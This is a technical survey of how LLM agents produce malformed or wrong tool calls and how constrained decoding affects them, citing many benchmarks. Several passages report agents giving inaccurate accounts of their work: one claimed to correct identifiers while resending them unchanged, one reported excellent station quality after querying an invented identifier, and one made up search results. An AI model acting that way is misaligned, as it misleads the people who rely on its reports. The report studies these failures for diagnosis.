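A checker normally stops at the first problem in a call, so it can undercount the errors it checks for later. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Of 658 failures, 588 (89.4%) were recorded at the JSON stage, 27 at the tool name, 40 at a missing parameter and 3 at a wrong value. The last three counts are minimums, because some of the 588 unreadable calls may also have had the wrong tool or wrong values.

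### Habits the model learned in training

The smallest models often fail at the format itself. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, these models wrote Python code instead of JSON, used lists where the tool needed named fields, or wrapped the call in explanations. These errors can be systematic. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed all 20 weather requests when it always chose the most likely token, but succeeded on 70% of them when it sampled tokens instead.

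Stronger models have more trouble with tools that look different from those they trained on. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks and changed only how the tools were declared. In one version, they merged all the functions in a domain into a single tool. For the travel company, this would mean replacing `cancel_booking` and `move_booking` with one `bookings` tool that takes an argument such as `"action": "cancel"`. Success fell by a median of 19 percentage points across the nine open-weight models. The Qwen3 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 models kept calling the old tool names, which no longer existed.

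To measure how much of the loss came from form alone, Liu and colleagues reran the tests and executed any call whose meaning was clear, even if it broke the schema. This recovered many failed runs for older models but almost none for the two Qwen3.5 models, which rarely made such errors. Newer models can still fail on an unfamiliar schema in other ways. The success rates of GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash varied by 32 points between equivalent versions of the tools, but those failures also include skipped steps and wrong values.

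Newer models aren't always better at following a schema. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) investigated failures in Pi, an open-source coding agent whose edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` or `in_file`, and Pi rejected the calls. The older Claude models didn't do this. The replacement text was correct in every rejected call that Ronacher inspected. When he continued one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts failed, but a fresh request to edit a file did not reproduce the error.

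Ronacher suspects that the models learned these errors from software that tolerates them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts alternative names for parameters and silently drops unknown fields. If Anthropic trains its models in a similar program, a call with an extra field still completes the task and earns the reward. Ronacher is guessing about private training methods, but Liu and colleagues have some evidence for the mechanism. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B several versions of the tools, and it learned the difficult ones only if the training environment rejected invalid calls. The training helped little with kinds of schema change that the model had not practised.

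### Escaping and truncation

In JSON, a quotation mark inside a string needs a backslash before it, and a line break must be written as `\n`. An agent emailing the sentence *She said "refund the card"* must write `She said \"refund the card\"`. Without the first backslash, the parser reads the quotation mark as the end of the string and fails at the next word. Program code is full of quotation marks and line breaks, so an agent that sends a code file as an argument has many chances to make this mistake.

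Long escaped strings may also cause errors after they end. Ronacher found that the invented fields appeared just after the model had closed a string of several hundred tokens, where either a brace could end the object or a comma could start another field. He thinks the model predicts an optional extra field there, as in Claude Code's edit tool, and makes up a name for it.

A token limit can cut off a call that was correct so far. If the response reaches its limit after `"refund_to": "ca`, the string and the object never close. This mostly affects calls with long arguments, or calls that follow long reasoning under the same limit. Retrying with the same limit may fail at the same place, so the developer needs to raise the limit or have the agent send less text at once.

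### Prompts and parsers

A model can also write bad calls because the serving software, which runs the model and handles requests, gives it a badly formatted prompt. A chat template turns the conversation and the tool declarations into the exact text format that the model saw in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer traced failures in Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when it ran on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. There were three separate faults:

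1. vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of making a call.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list. The template expected a string, so it printed the list's code into the prompt.
3. The parser expected call identifiers such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded a call that was otherwise valid. The model tended to write these identifiers when the conversation contained calls from another system with the same short form.

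Fixing the template raised the number of valid calls from 218 to 1,007 on the same 4,000 requests. But the share of calls that passed the schema check fell from 88% (218 of 248) to 76% (1,007 of 1,325), because the broken version rarely made a call. A host can therefore have a high validity rate while failing to produce most of the calls it should.

Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's own service prevents these calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM lacked for this model.

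NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) separates failures of the company's serving software from those of the models. Total failures for MiniMax 2.7 fell after the release, but the number of remaining parser failures did not change. The software around the model also causes problems more generally. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, which covers bugs in agent frameworks as well as bad model output, found that mismatched data schemas were the most common root cause, accounting for 28.0% of 385 faults.

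### One model, many hosts

The same open-weight model can behave differently depending on where a developer rents it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures this by sending 4,000 requests to each host. Schema accuracy is the share of responses with tool calls that pass schema validation. These are the results from 15 November 2025 for hosts that served both versions of Kimi K2:

| Host or serving software | K2-0905 | K2-Thinking |
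|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.77% | 98.96% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.46% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.91% |
| Chutes | 96.70% | 83.05% |
| vLLM | 76.00% | 87.22% |
| SGLang | 73.13% | 95.52% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.44% | 95.74% |
| Together | 71.96% | 84.63% |

A host's result with one version does not reliably predict its result with the other. DeepInfra had no invalid calls with K2-0905 but many with K2-Thinking, while AtlasCloud improved by 23 points. With K2-0905, six hosts or serving programs scored between 72% and 76%. A lack of constrained decoding probably explains much of this cluster. If so, Moonshot's 100% reflects both the model and its safeguards.

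The verifier also checks whether a host makes tool calls in response to the same requests as Moonshot's own service. Groq's K2-0905 calls were all valid, but its score on this test was 69.52%, below the 80% Moonshot considers acceptable. With K2-Thinking, Chutes made 3,657 calls and Moonshot made 1,958.

These figures shouldn't be read as error rates for everyday use. EvalScope, which offers its own version of the test, notes that a few earlier messages in the test conversations contain malformed JSON, which a model may copy. Moonshot has since replaced the verifier with a broader one, introduced in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* alongside Kimi K2.6. There it says that wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature, caused many of the odd benchmark results users had reported, and that its own service now enforces the right settings.

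### Worlds with a fixed list of commands

ALFWorld and Robotouille, a simulated kitchen, are stricter than JSON because an action must match an entry in the current list of valid commands word for word. In an example from *HaReCAP* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent has decided to "pick up onion1 from board1", but the kitchen accepts only `Pick up onion1 from board1 using robot1`, so the agent calls the model again just to find the right wording. Among successful runs with Qwen3.5-27B, such calls made up 24% to 30% of all model calls in Robotouille and 46% in ALFWorld. Replacing many of them with rules taken from earlier successful runs saved 15% to 20% of tokens on tasks that the agent solved both with and without the rules, and barely changed the success rate in Robotouille.

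The list of valid commands changes with the state of the world. The kitchen may reject a correctly worded command because the onion is no longer on the board, so a count of rejected commands combines malformed actions with other errors.

A strict text format can also make a model look less capable than it is. When *UniACE* replaced the text commands in a set of database tasks with structured tool calls, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Judging by the traces, most of the gain probably came from fewer parsing failures. GPT-3.5-Turbo is obsolete, but the same problem may partly explain its low scores on older benchmarks.

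### Edits that must match a file

A coding agent often has to write a second format inside its call. The schema may require only a string, while the editing tool expects that string to follow strict rules of its own. Three formats are common:

- Search and replace quotes the old text exactly and gives the new text.
- A patch, or diff, lists the removed and added lines, usually with some unchanged lines around them.
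- A line-range edit gives the numbers of the lines to replace.

A patch that breaks the rules of its format is malformed, while a correctly formatted edit that quotes text missing from the file has a bad parameter. Failure rates for edits often include both kinds of error.

*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) compared three edit formats on 180 small bugs in the code of React, a web library. OpenAI's patch format was the worst for nearly all of the 16 models. With it, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed. Another format, "hashline", labels each line with a short code that the agent can cite instead of quoting the line. Switching from patches to hashline raised Grok Code Fast 1's success rate from 6.7% to 68.3%.

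Hashline's advantage over search and replace is less certain. In nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace*, a smaller test with three models and three programming languages, Gemini 3 Flash solved 95% of the Python tasks with search and replace and 70% with hashline. The difference was smaller in TypeScript and Rust, and each percentage is based on only 20 tasks. The test didn't include patches, so it doesn't contradict the finding that patches work badly.

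nwyin also looked at why search-and-replace edits failed. Of 134 edits, 20 failed: about 11 quoted text that the model had invented, about 8 included line numbers that weren't part of the file, and one had stray whitespace. A tool that tolerates small differences in spacing would have rescued at most one of them.

Tolerance can also let the tool change the wrong place without reporting an error. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) altered files between the agent's reading and its edit. Exact search and replace and patches never misapplied an edit silently. Fuzzy matching, which accepts similar text, did so for 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts. Line ranges were also dangerous, because line 40 still exists but holds different text after someone inserts ten lines above it. Models struggle with line numbers even in unchanged files. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), formats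 that relied on them did far worse than rewriting all the code, and printing the numbers beside the code didn't solve the problem.

Quoting the text to be replaced exactly is safe only if the tool also rejects quotes that match more than one place. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted edits known to be correct into search-and-replace form and applied them with a tool that changes the first match. Only 81% to 94% of the edits came out right, and every failure involved text that occurred more than once in the file.

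### How common malformed calls are in 2026

In ordinary tool calling, malformed actions are now rare for the strongest models and still common for some others. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEscapeBench*, tested agents in simulated escape rooms with unfamiliar tools, where each tool may need results from several earlier ones. They report the average number of errors and calls per puzzle, which gives these rates per 100 calls for puzzles with 20 linked tools and items:

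| Model | Missing parameter | Target is not a tool | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The three best models, which have since had successors, failed 29% to 47% of these puzzles, so malformed calls can't have been their main problem. MiniMax-M2 left out parameters in about 1% of its calls on the easiest puzzles and 9% on these, which suggests that long tasks made it more prone to this error. GPT-5 doesn't show this pattern, as it left out parameters in 12.5% of its calls on the easiest puzzles.

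Whether a model can write parseable calls doesn't depend on size alone. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B produced them in 98.3% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on the dataset. The models that failed in *Beyond Fluent Generation* were of similar size, but at least two of them were from the older Qwen2.5 family.

Other figures sound higher because they are shares of failed runs, not of all calls. For example, *UniACE* attributes 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures and 16.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's to parsing.

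### Which errors a study counts

Studies also differ on whether to count errors that the agent corrects. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed 142 failed runs with 3,656 turns and recorded only the first step in each run that the agent failed to complete. They left out slips, such as a mistyped command, that the agent fixed without affecting the outcome. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, describes the opposite approach in *Auto Exacto*. It checks every call a model returns for invalid JSON, unknown tools and schema mismatches.

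Suppose the travel agent sends `credit card`, reads the error, sends `card` and completes the refund. OpenRouter would record an error for the first request, while Song and colleagues would record no failure. Their rule suits a study of why tasks fail, but it leaves out the extra work of retrying, which can be substantial. In _can1357's benchmark, Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens with a different edit format because it no longer made repeated failed edits.

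OpenRouter's rate also counts requests rather than individual calls, so one bad call out of five makes the whole request an error. If 2% of calls are invalid and the errors are independent, 9.6% of requests with five calls each will count as errors (1 − 0.98⁵). Calls that the model writes as ordinary text don't affect the rate, because OpenRouter includes only responses that the host has marked as tool calls.

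## Forcing valid syntax during generation

Constrained decoding can prevent most malformed calls. Before sampling each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the schema. The model needs no extra training.

Early programs for constrained decoding commonly rechecked the model's whole vocabulary for every token. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, showed how to work out the permitted tokens in advance, and released their method in the Outlines library. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer constrained decoding as a "strict" mode that developers can switch on for a tool.

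### One step of a constrained call

The software works as follows:

1. Compile the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which characters lead from one state to the next. For `cancel_booking`, one state means "just after the opening quotation mark of the refund value".
2. Follow the text written so far through the automaton to find the current state.
3. Keep every token from which a valid call is still possible, and set the probability of the rest to zero. The token `vou` can stay because `cher` can follow it. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state "live" if some path leads from it to a complete output and "dead" if none does.
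4. Renormalise, which means scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Draw a token, add it to the text and go back to step 2, until the call is complete or the response reaches its token limit.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to this:

```
Z = sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens

new probability = old probability / Z    (permitted token)
new probability = 0                      (forbidden token)
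```

Suppose the travel company's agent has said it will refund the card and has written the call as far as `"refund_to": "`. The schema permits only `card` and `voucher`. The table shows invented probabilities for the next token before and after the software applies this mask.

| Next token | Case A, before | Case A, after | Case B, before | Case B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `card` | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
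| `voucher` | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| `credit` | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| all others | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

In case A, the mask mostly does what the developer wants. It removes the 22% of draws that would have led to an invalid call and moves most of that probability to `card`.

In case B, the model is about to write `credit card`, which has the right meaning but breaks the schema. The mask removes `credit`, so the software has to choose between two values to which the model gave low probability, and `voucher` is twice as probable as `card`. Because the mask doesn't account for `credit card` and `card` meaning the same thing, it turns a malformed action into both a bad parameter and a plan–action disconnect.

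The mask still raises the chance of a correct first call in case B from 3% to 33%. But without the mask, 91% of the calls would fail validation, and the agent could read the error message and try again with `card`. With the mask, two thirds of the customers get a voucher and the tool reports success. A fair test of constrained decoding therefore has to include what the agent does after a rejected call. Developers can make case B less likely by choosing permitted values that the model would write without the mask.

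### Tokens that cross boundaries

A token can end one part of a structure and begin the next. In Willard and Louf's example, the token `oo(` in the Python line `def foo(): pass` finishes the function's name and opens its parameter list. In JSON, a single token may close a string and the object around it. The software therefore has to run each token through the automaton character by character, rather than just look up which symbol comes next. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens to check. Willard and Louf do this once, before generation starts, and store the permitted tokens for each state. Looking them up during generation then takes roughly the same time regardless of vocabulary size.

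This works for patterns such as dates, but JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, which an automaton with a fixed number of states can't track. Engines for such formats add a stack, which lists the structures that are still open. The stack can grow without limit, so these engines can't store a complete mask for every possible stack.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, found that engines rarely need to check the whole stack. Whether a token is valid usually depends only on the current position in the grammar, so their engine, also called XGrammar, stores those answers in advance. It checks the whole stack only for tokens that close the current structure and then continue. For JSON and Llama 3.1, there were 1,134 such tokens, which the engine cut to 120 by discarding those whose remaining characters could not follow in any surrounding structure. It also computes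 the mask while the graphics processor runs the model. The paper reports up to 100 times less delay per token than earlier engines.

Valid syntax is harder to enforce for agents because the available tools can change with every request, and one response can contain both ordinary text and calls. XGrammar had to compile each new set of tools from scratch. Its successor, *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong et al., 2026), reuses the parts that different sets have in common. When each request drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908, no two requests had the same full grammar, but 95.6% of the smaller parts were reusable. XGrammar-2 lets the model write freely until it produces the tag that opens a call to a particular tool, then enforces that tool's schema until the call ends.

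In the developers' own tests, compilation took about 10 milliseconds with XGrammar-2 and more than a second with XGrammar. Complete responses took at most 6% longer than without constraints. Another engine, llguidance, added about 0.25 milliseconds per token in OpenAI's response format and more than 1 millisecond in Llama's.

Constrained decoding can save time when the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the rest of a required field name, because an engine can insert that text without having the model generate it. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured 6.4 milliseconds per token for the Guidance engine on function-call schemas, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Another engine, Outlines, took 30.3 milliseconds per token, after 3.5 seconds of compilation. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) also found a slowdown, with constrained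 runs on school maths problems taking 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as runs with a simple prompt.

### What strict mode guarantees

The call will parse and satisfy the schema if the engine supports every feature of the schema and the model finishes the call, but either condition can fail.

An engine can reject a schema that contains an unsupported feature or ignore the feature. Rejection is safer because the developer learns of the problem at once. If the travel company adds a date pattern and the engine ignores it, the engine will still allow `5 December 2026`.

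Geng and colleagues tested six engines on about 10,000 real schemas. The table gives results for function calls and for large schemas with 100 to 500 fields. "Accepted" is the share of schemas that the engine processed without an error, and "valid" is the share for which it also produced valid output.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid |
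|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | – |

OpenAI and Gemini accepted fewer schemas but, in these two groups, always followed the ones they accepted. XGrammar accepted more schemas but enforced them less strictly. In the official JSON Schema test suite, it let invalid output through in 38 of the 45 feature categories, while Guidance did so in one. Guidance more often failed to compile a schema. The open-source engines ran with a very small model and 40-second time limits, which account for many of Outlines' failures. The Guidance project published the benchmark in which its engine did best. The results date from January 2025, so they are better evidence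 of the trade-off between accepting schemas and enforcing them than of how today's services perform.

A call can also fail under constrained decoding if it reaches the token limit, because an incomplete call can't run even when every token so far has followed the schema. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Responses that ran out of tokens could explain the remaining invalid outputs.

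Finally, the guarantee applies only once a call has begun. If the engine allows free text between calls, the model can refuse the request, answer from memory, or announce a cancellation without making the call. It can also write the call as ordinary text without the opening tag, so the engine never applies the schema.

### When the mask blocks a call, or forces one

Developers often want the agent's final reply in JSON too, so that another program can read it. Enforcing that format from the first token may block tool calls altogether. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found this problem in a business agent that researches companies. They tested six open-weight models, with five runs per condition. All six called tools in every run without a schema for the reply, but none did in any run with a schema, even when a setting required a tool call. The proprietary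 GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected.

The researchers traced the cause for the Qwen models in one serving program, SGLang. These models open a tool call with a tag that begins with an angle bracket, and a JSON object can't begin with that character, so the mask blocked the call from the start. In some replies the model wrote the field `"need_search": true` but didn't search, and in others it made up search results.

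The software causes the `need_search` reply, although in a trace it looks as if the agent failed to carry out its plan. This is why further training of the model didn't help. Letting the agent call its tools without a schema first, then enforcing the schema in a second request for the final reply, restored tool use to 100% but required an extra model call.

Restricting the model to a list of tool names can cause the opposite problem, in which it picks a tool when none is suitable. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which had to pick one of ten tools or answer `None`. In half of the cases, no tool was suitable. Restricting the smallest model's one-line English answers to the eleven options raised its correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered its correct `None` answers from 59.0% to 35.5%, even though `None` was one of the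 options.

Lee also compared the restricted answers with free answers of up to 256 tokens. In four of the six combinations of model and language, the restricted models were worse at recognising that no tool fitted, by up to 29.5 percentage points. This comparison changes the length of the answer as well as the mask. Of the 698 answers that the mask corrected to `None`, 545 had contained no readable choice before, so the mask was mostly making the output readable. The results cover only small models, but they show that adding a "none of these" option doesn't ensure that a model will use it.

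### The dispute over format and reasoning

Constrained decoding became controversial after Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning. They compared free-form answers with answers written in a required format and with free-form answers that a model then converted into that format. Stricter formats generally hurt reasoning more. On a medical classification task, however, JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results, perhaps because it limited the model to the possible answers.

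Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, published a rebuttal. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt blamed the decline on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. They then ran three of the disputed tasks with Kurt's prompts and Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on school maths problems was 80.1% without constraints and 81.6% to 83.8% with them. The other two tasks showed small gains or no change.

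Part of the disagreement came from treating two changes as one. A developer who turns on JSON output usually both asks for JSON in the prompt and masks invalid tokens. *The Format Tax* measures the two effects separately. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent proprietary models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that the same format could be harmless for strong models and very harmful for weaker ones.

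One of those three models, GPT-5.4-nano, still did much worse when a mask forced it to write XML. Its accuracy on competition maths fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders instead of worked solutions. It had no such problem with JSON, and Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that its training for structured output covered only JSON.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that a suitable mask can't reduce accuracy at all. Their proof holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without a mask, and let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the shares of probability that the mask permits at each step towards that answer. Then:

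```
probability with the mask = P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)
```

Each *Z* is at most 1, so the result can't be smaller than *P*. In case B of the refund example, the increase is from 0.03 to 0.33. The proof holds only if the schema permits the correct answer, and it doesn't cover masks applied during the reasoning, which can help or hurt. In tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding whenever the prompt and required format were the same.

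The proof is compatible with the 1.6-point loss in *The Format Tax* because the two papers count correct answers differently. *The Format Tax* gives credit for a right answer inside broken JSON, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong. Their rule is closer to tool calling, because a call with broken JSON doesn't run. Neither paper tests tool calls, though, and *The Format Tax* warns against applying its results to them.

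*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that enforcing a schema during generation can make the values in tool calls less accurate. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to create calendar events from 200 requests. When the prompt asked for JSON, every call satisfied the schema and 91.5% had the right values. When the software enforced the same schema, every call was again valid, but only 48.0% had the right values. All 104 incorrect calls had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, and 102 had no other error.

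Ray attributes the result to small models having little capacity to spare for formatting. But the model produced valid JSON in both conditions, so a mask that blocked only invalid tokens would have had almost nothing to block. If the prompts were identical, the engine must have done something more, such as forcing a particular field order or spacing. This would also fit the concentration of errors in one field. The result is a good reason to test a strict mode on real calls before relying on it, but weak evidence that enforcing valid syntax harms reasoning in general.

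Masks can also interfere with how a model divides text into tokens. *SGLang* (2023) notes that strings and tokens don't correspond one to one. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write `89,000`, but the mask blocks the comma and the model writes `890000` instead, which is a valid number but ten times too large.

### Reasoning first, then a constrained call

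Researchers on both sides of the dispute recommend letting the model reason freely and applying the schema only to the result. Commonly, the model either answers in ordinary text and converts the answer in a second request, or reasons in a separate passage before writing the formatted answer in the same response.

In *The Format Tax*, a second request and separate reasoning both recovered most of the lost accuracy. Compared with writing the formatted answer directly, a second request significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in two. Separate reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. The second request roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that added fewer than 15 tokens, in which the software starts masking only when the model finishes its reasoning.

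Ray found a similar pattern in a smaller test with four small models. The models got 26.8% of answers right when the schema applied from the start and 40.7% when they solved the problem first. The calendar test doesn't add independent support for this pattern, because its "delayed" version repackaged the answers from the unconstrained run.

Many tool-using agents already reason before they write a call, and the schema applies only to the call. The evidence that format constraints harm reasoning therefore matters less for them than for a model that must put all its reasoning inside a JSON field. It matters more when a developer switches reasoning off to save time.

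### Wrong values that the mask permits

A tighter schema can let the mask block some bad parameters. In one task, Nguyen and colleagues had the model join the last letters of four names and restricted its answer to exactly four letters, which ruled out many wrong answers. Restrictions of this kind gave more consistent gains than enforcing the format alone, up to 17.4%.

The travel company could do the same by writing a new schema for each customer that lists only that customer's bookings. The agent then couldn't cancel a stranger's booking, `B-240`, by mistake, but it could still cancel the wrong one of the customer's own. The list also has to be complete, because if `B-204` is missing, the mask makes the correct call impossible. Similarly, a customer who asks for a bank transfer can get only a card refund or a voucher from this tool, unless the agent stops and asks.

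Other errors can occur however strict the schema is. A date pattern accepts both `2026-12-05` and `2027-12-05`, so it can't catch a wrong year. The schema also doesn't connect the refund field to the agent's stated plan, so an agent that has just promised a card refund can still send `voucher`.

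## Bad parameters and the sources of wrong values

When a tool call passes every schema check but contains a wrong value, the fix depends on where that value came from. A clearer tool description helps an agent that wrote a date in the wrong format, but not an agent that made up a booking number because the customer never gave one.

### Six sources

Suppose the travel company's agent also has a search tool, `find_bookings`. It has two optional parameters: `destination`, which filters the results, and `limit`, which is 10 unless the agent changes it. A wrong value can then arise in six ways:

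| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread from the request | The customer writes "5 December" and the agent sends `2026-12-15` |
| Copied wrongly from an earlier result | The search returns B-204 and B-240, and the agent cancels the wrong one |
| Invented | The customer gives no booking number, and the agent sends `B-100` without searching |
| Left at a poor default | The customer has 14 bookings, and B-204 is not among the ten that the search returns |
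| Needlessly restrictive | The agent adds `"destination": "Paris"`, which the customer never mentioned, and misses a trip to Rome |
| Format documented only in prose | The agent sends `5 December 2026`, but the description asks for YYYY-MM-DD |

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes runs with several of these errors. One user asked for the likely gender of someone named Alex from the United States. The agent left out the country, so the tool answered for people named Alex in general. Another user, a project manager hoping to move into the tech industry, asked for suitable jobs. The agent searched for "tech industry" in the United States, which left out the user's experience and added a country the user hadn't mentioned. In a third run, the user wanted the first three articles on dark matter, and the agent made up the article identifiers `0,1,2,3`.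 When the tool rejected them, the agent said it was correcting the list but gave the same four numbers.

Researchers have also found that agents make errors when copying values between calls. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs as one of four classes of failure for agents in simulated customer service. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) cites work by Maekawa and colleagues, who found that models carry outdated or wrong arguments through a chain of calls even when every call is well-formed.

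An invented value is most dangerous when the tool accepts it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent analysing data from a simulated factory. The agent looked up the bonding station under the identifier `BOND-1`, which did not exist. The query returned no rows, which the agent took to mean there had been no failures, so it reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

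Some invented values are correct. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts a value as ungrounded whenever the user never gave it, explicitly or implicitly, even if the guess is correct. Under this report's definition, a correct guess is not a bad parameter, because the call suits the task. Figures for invented values therefore include some harmless calls, though guessing can still produce a wrong value in a later call.

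### How often agents invent values

Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, tested nine open-weight models, each with reasoning on and off, on 2,126 requests for 157 tools used in medical imaging and biomedical research. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of their calls contained at least one value with no source in the request or the tool's schema. Most of these values were for settings the user hadn't mentioned, such as file paths and model-training options. At most 0.8% of calls contained a value that violated the schema, although three models also used undeclared parameter names in up to 3.6% of their calls.

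The published counts also show how often a model chose the right tool but got a stated value wrong or left out a required one:

| Model | Stated value wrong, or required value missing | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 2.8% | 13.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, reasoning on | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning on | 9.9% | 5.5% |

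The first column covers calls to the right tool for complete requests. The second covers all of a model's calls, including those for requests that lacked a required value, so the two are only roughly comparable. Even so, the larger models in the table invented values more often than they mishandled the values they were given. The second column is also a low estimate, because the researchers treated any value that appeared in the request as having a source, even if it belonged to a different parameter. They didn't run the tools, so the results don't show how many of the invented settings would have spoiled an analysis.

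Tzanis and Klontzas ran this test to compare the models with an agent that never writes a value itself. A program collects candidate values from the request and the schema, and a model picks one of them or "not specified". This agent can't invent a value, but it can still choose the wrong one. The best version filled in 97.0% of the stated values correctly, about the same as the best ordinary agent (97.2%).

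Agents invent values much more often when they need an identifier they have never seen. In an experiment with the factory tools, Qwen3-32B made up identifiers in 31 of 72 calls. *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), which covers the same experiment, notes that at least 11 of the 72 calls went to tools that take no identifier, so the rate among the remaining calls was at least 51%. The researchers had deliberately removed the lists of valid identifiers from the schemas, so the result does not measure how the model performs with well-designed tools. With the lists in place, the rate was zero, as it would be for any model restricted to valid identifiers.

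Coding agents make similar assumptions about the computer they work on. *StateMirror* (2026) analyses 9,595 tool calls that rested on false assumptions. More than 85% of these assumptions concerned files or the names available in a Python program. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to retry with correct information. In 30.3% of cases it never retried.

### The Butterfly study

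Xiong and colleagues tried to find the causes of wrong values by changing what the agent reads. They first examined runs by ToolLLaMA, a model trained for tool use, and sorted the failures into five types:

- Missing information: the agent leaves out a parameter that the task needs.
- Redundant information: the agent adds a valid parameter that the user didn't ask for.
- Task deviation: the value doesn't match the task, such as the region `US` for a question about Australia.
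- Specification mismatch: the value has a type, range or format that the tool's documentation rules out.
- Hallucinated name: the agent uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have.

The last two are malformed actions if the schema enforces the documented format and forbids undeclared fields. A call with missing information is malformed only if the missing parameter is required. The remaining failures are bad parameters.

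The researchers then collected 600 correct runs from each of four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA-v2. They repeated each run 15 times, with a different change to its inputs each time:

- Six changes affected the tool's documentation. They removed the descriptions of required parameters, removed the examples, took descriptions from unrelated tools, swapped two descriptions, reordered the descriptions, or declared the wrong data types.
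- Four affected the user's request. They removed the first value, removed the last value, replaced values with complicated descriptions, or added distracting information that resembled the real values.
- Five affected the tool's results. They replaced field names with meaningless ones such as `Object_1`, added a prefix to identifiers, rewrote field names in camel case (`bookingId`), rewrote them with underscores (`booking_id`), or broke the JSON.

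This produced 9,000 altered runs per model. The researchers compared each run's parameters with those in the original correct run and recorded any of the five types of failure. The table shows the percentage of runs with task deviation for eight of the changes.

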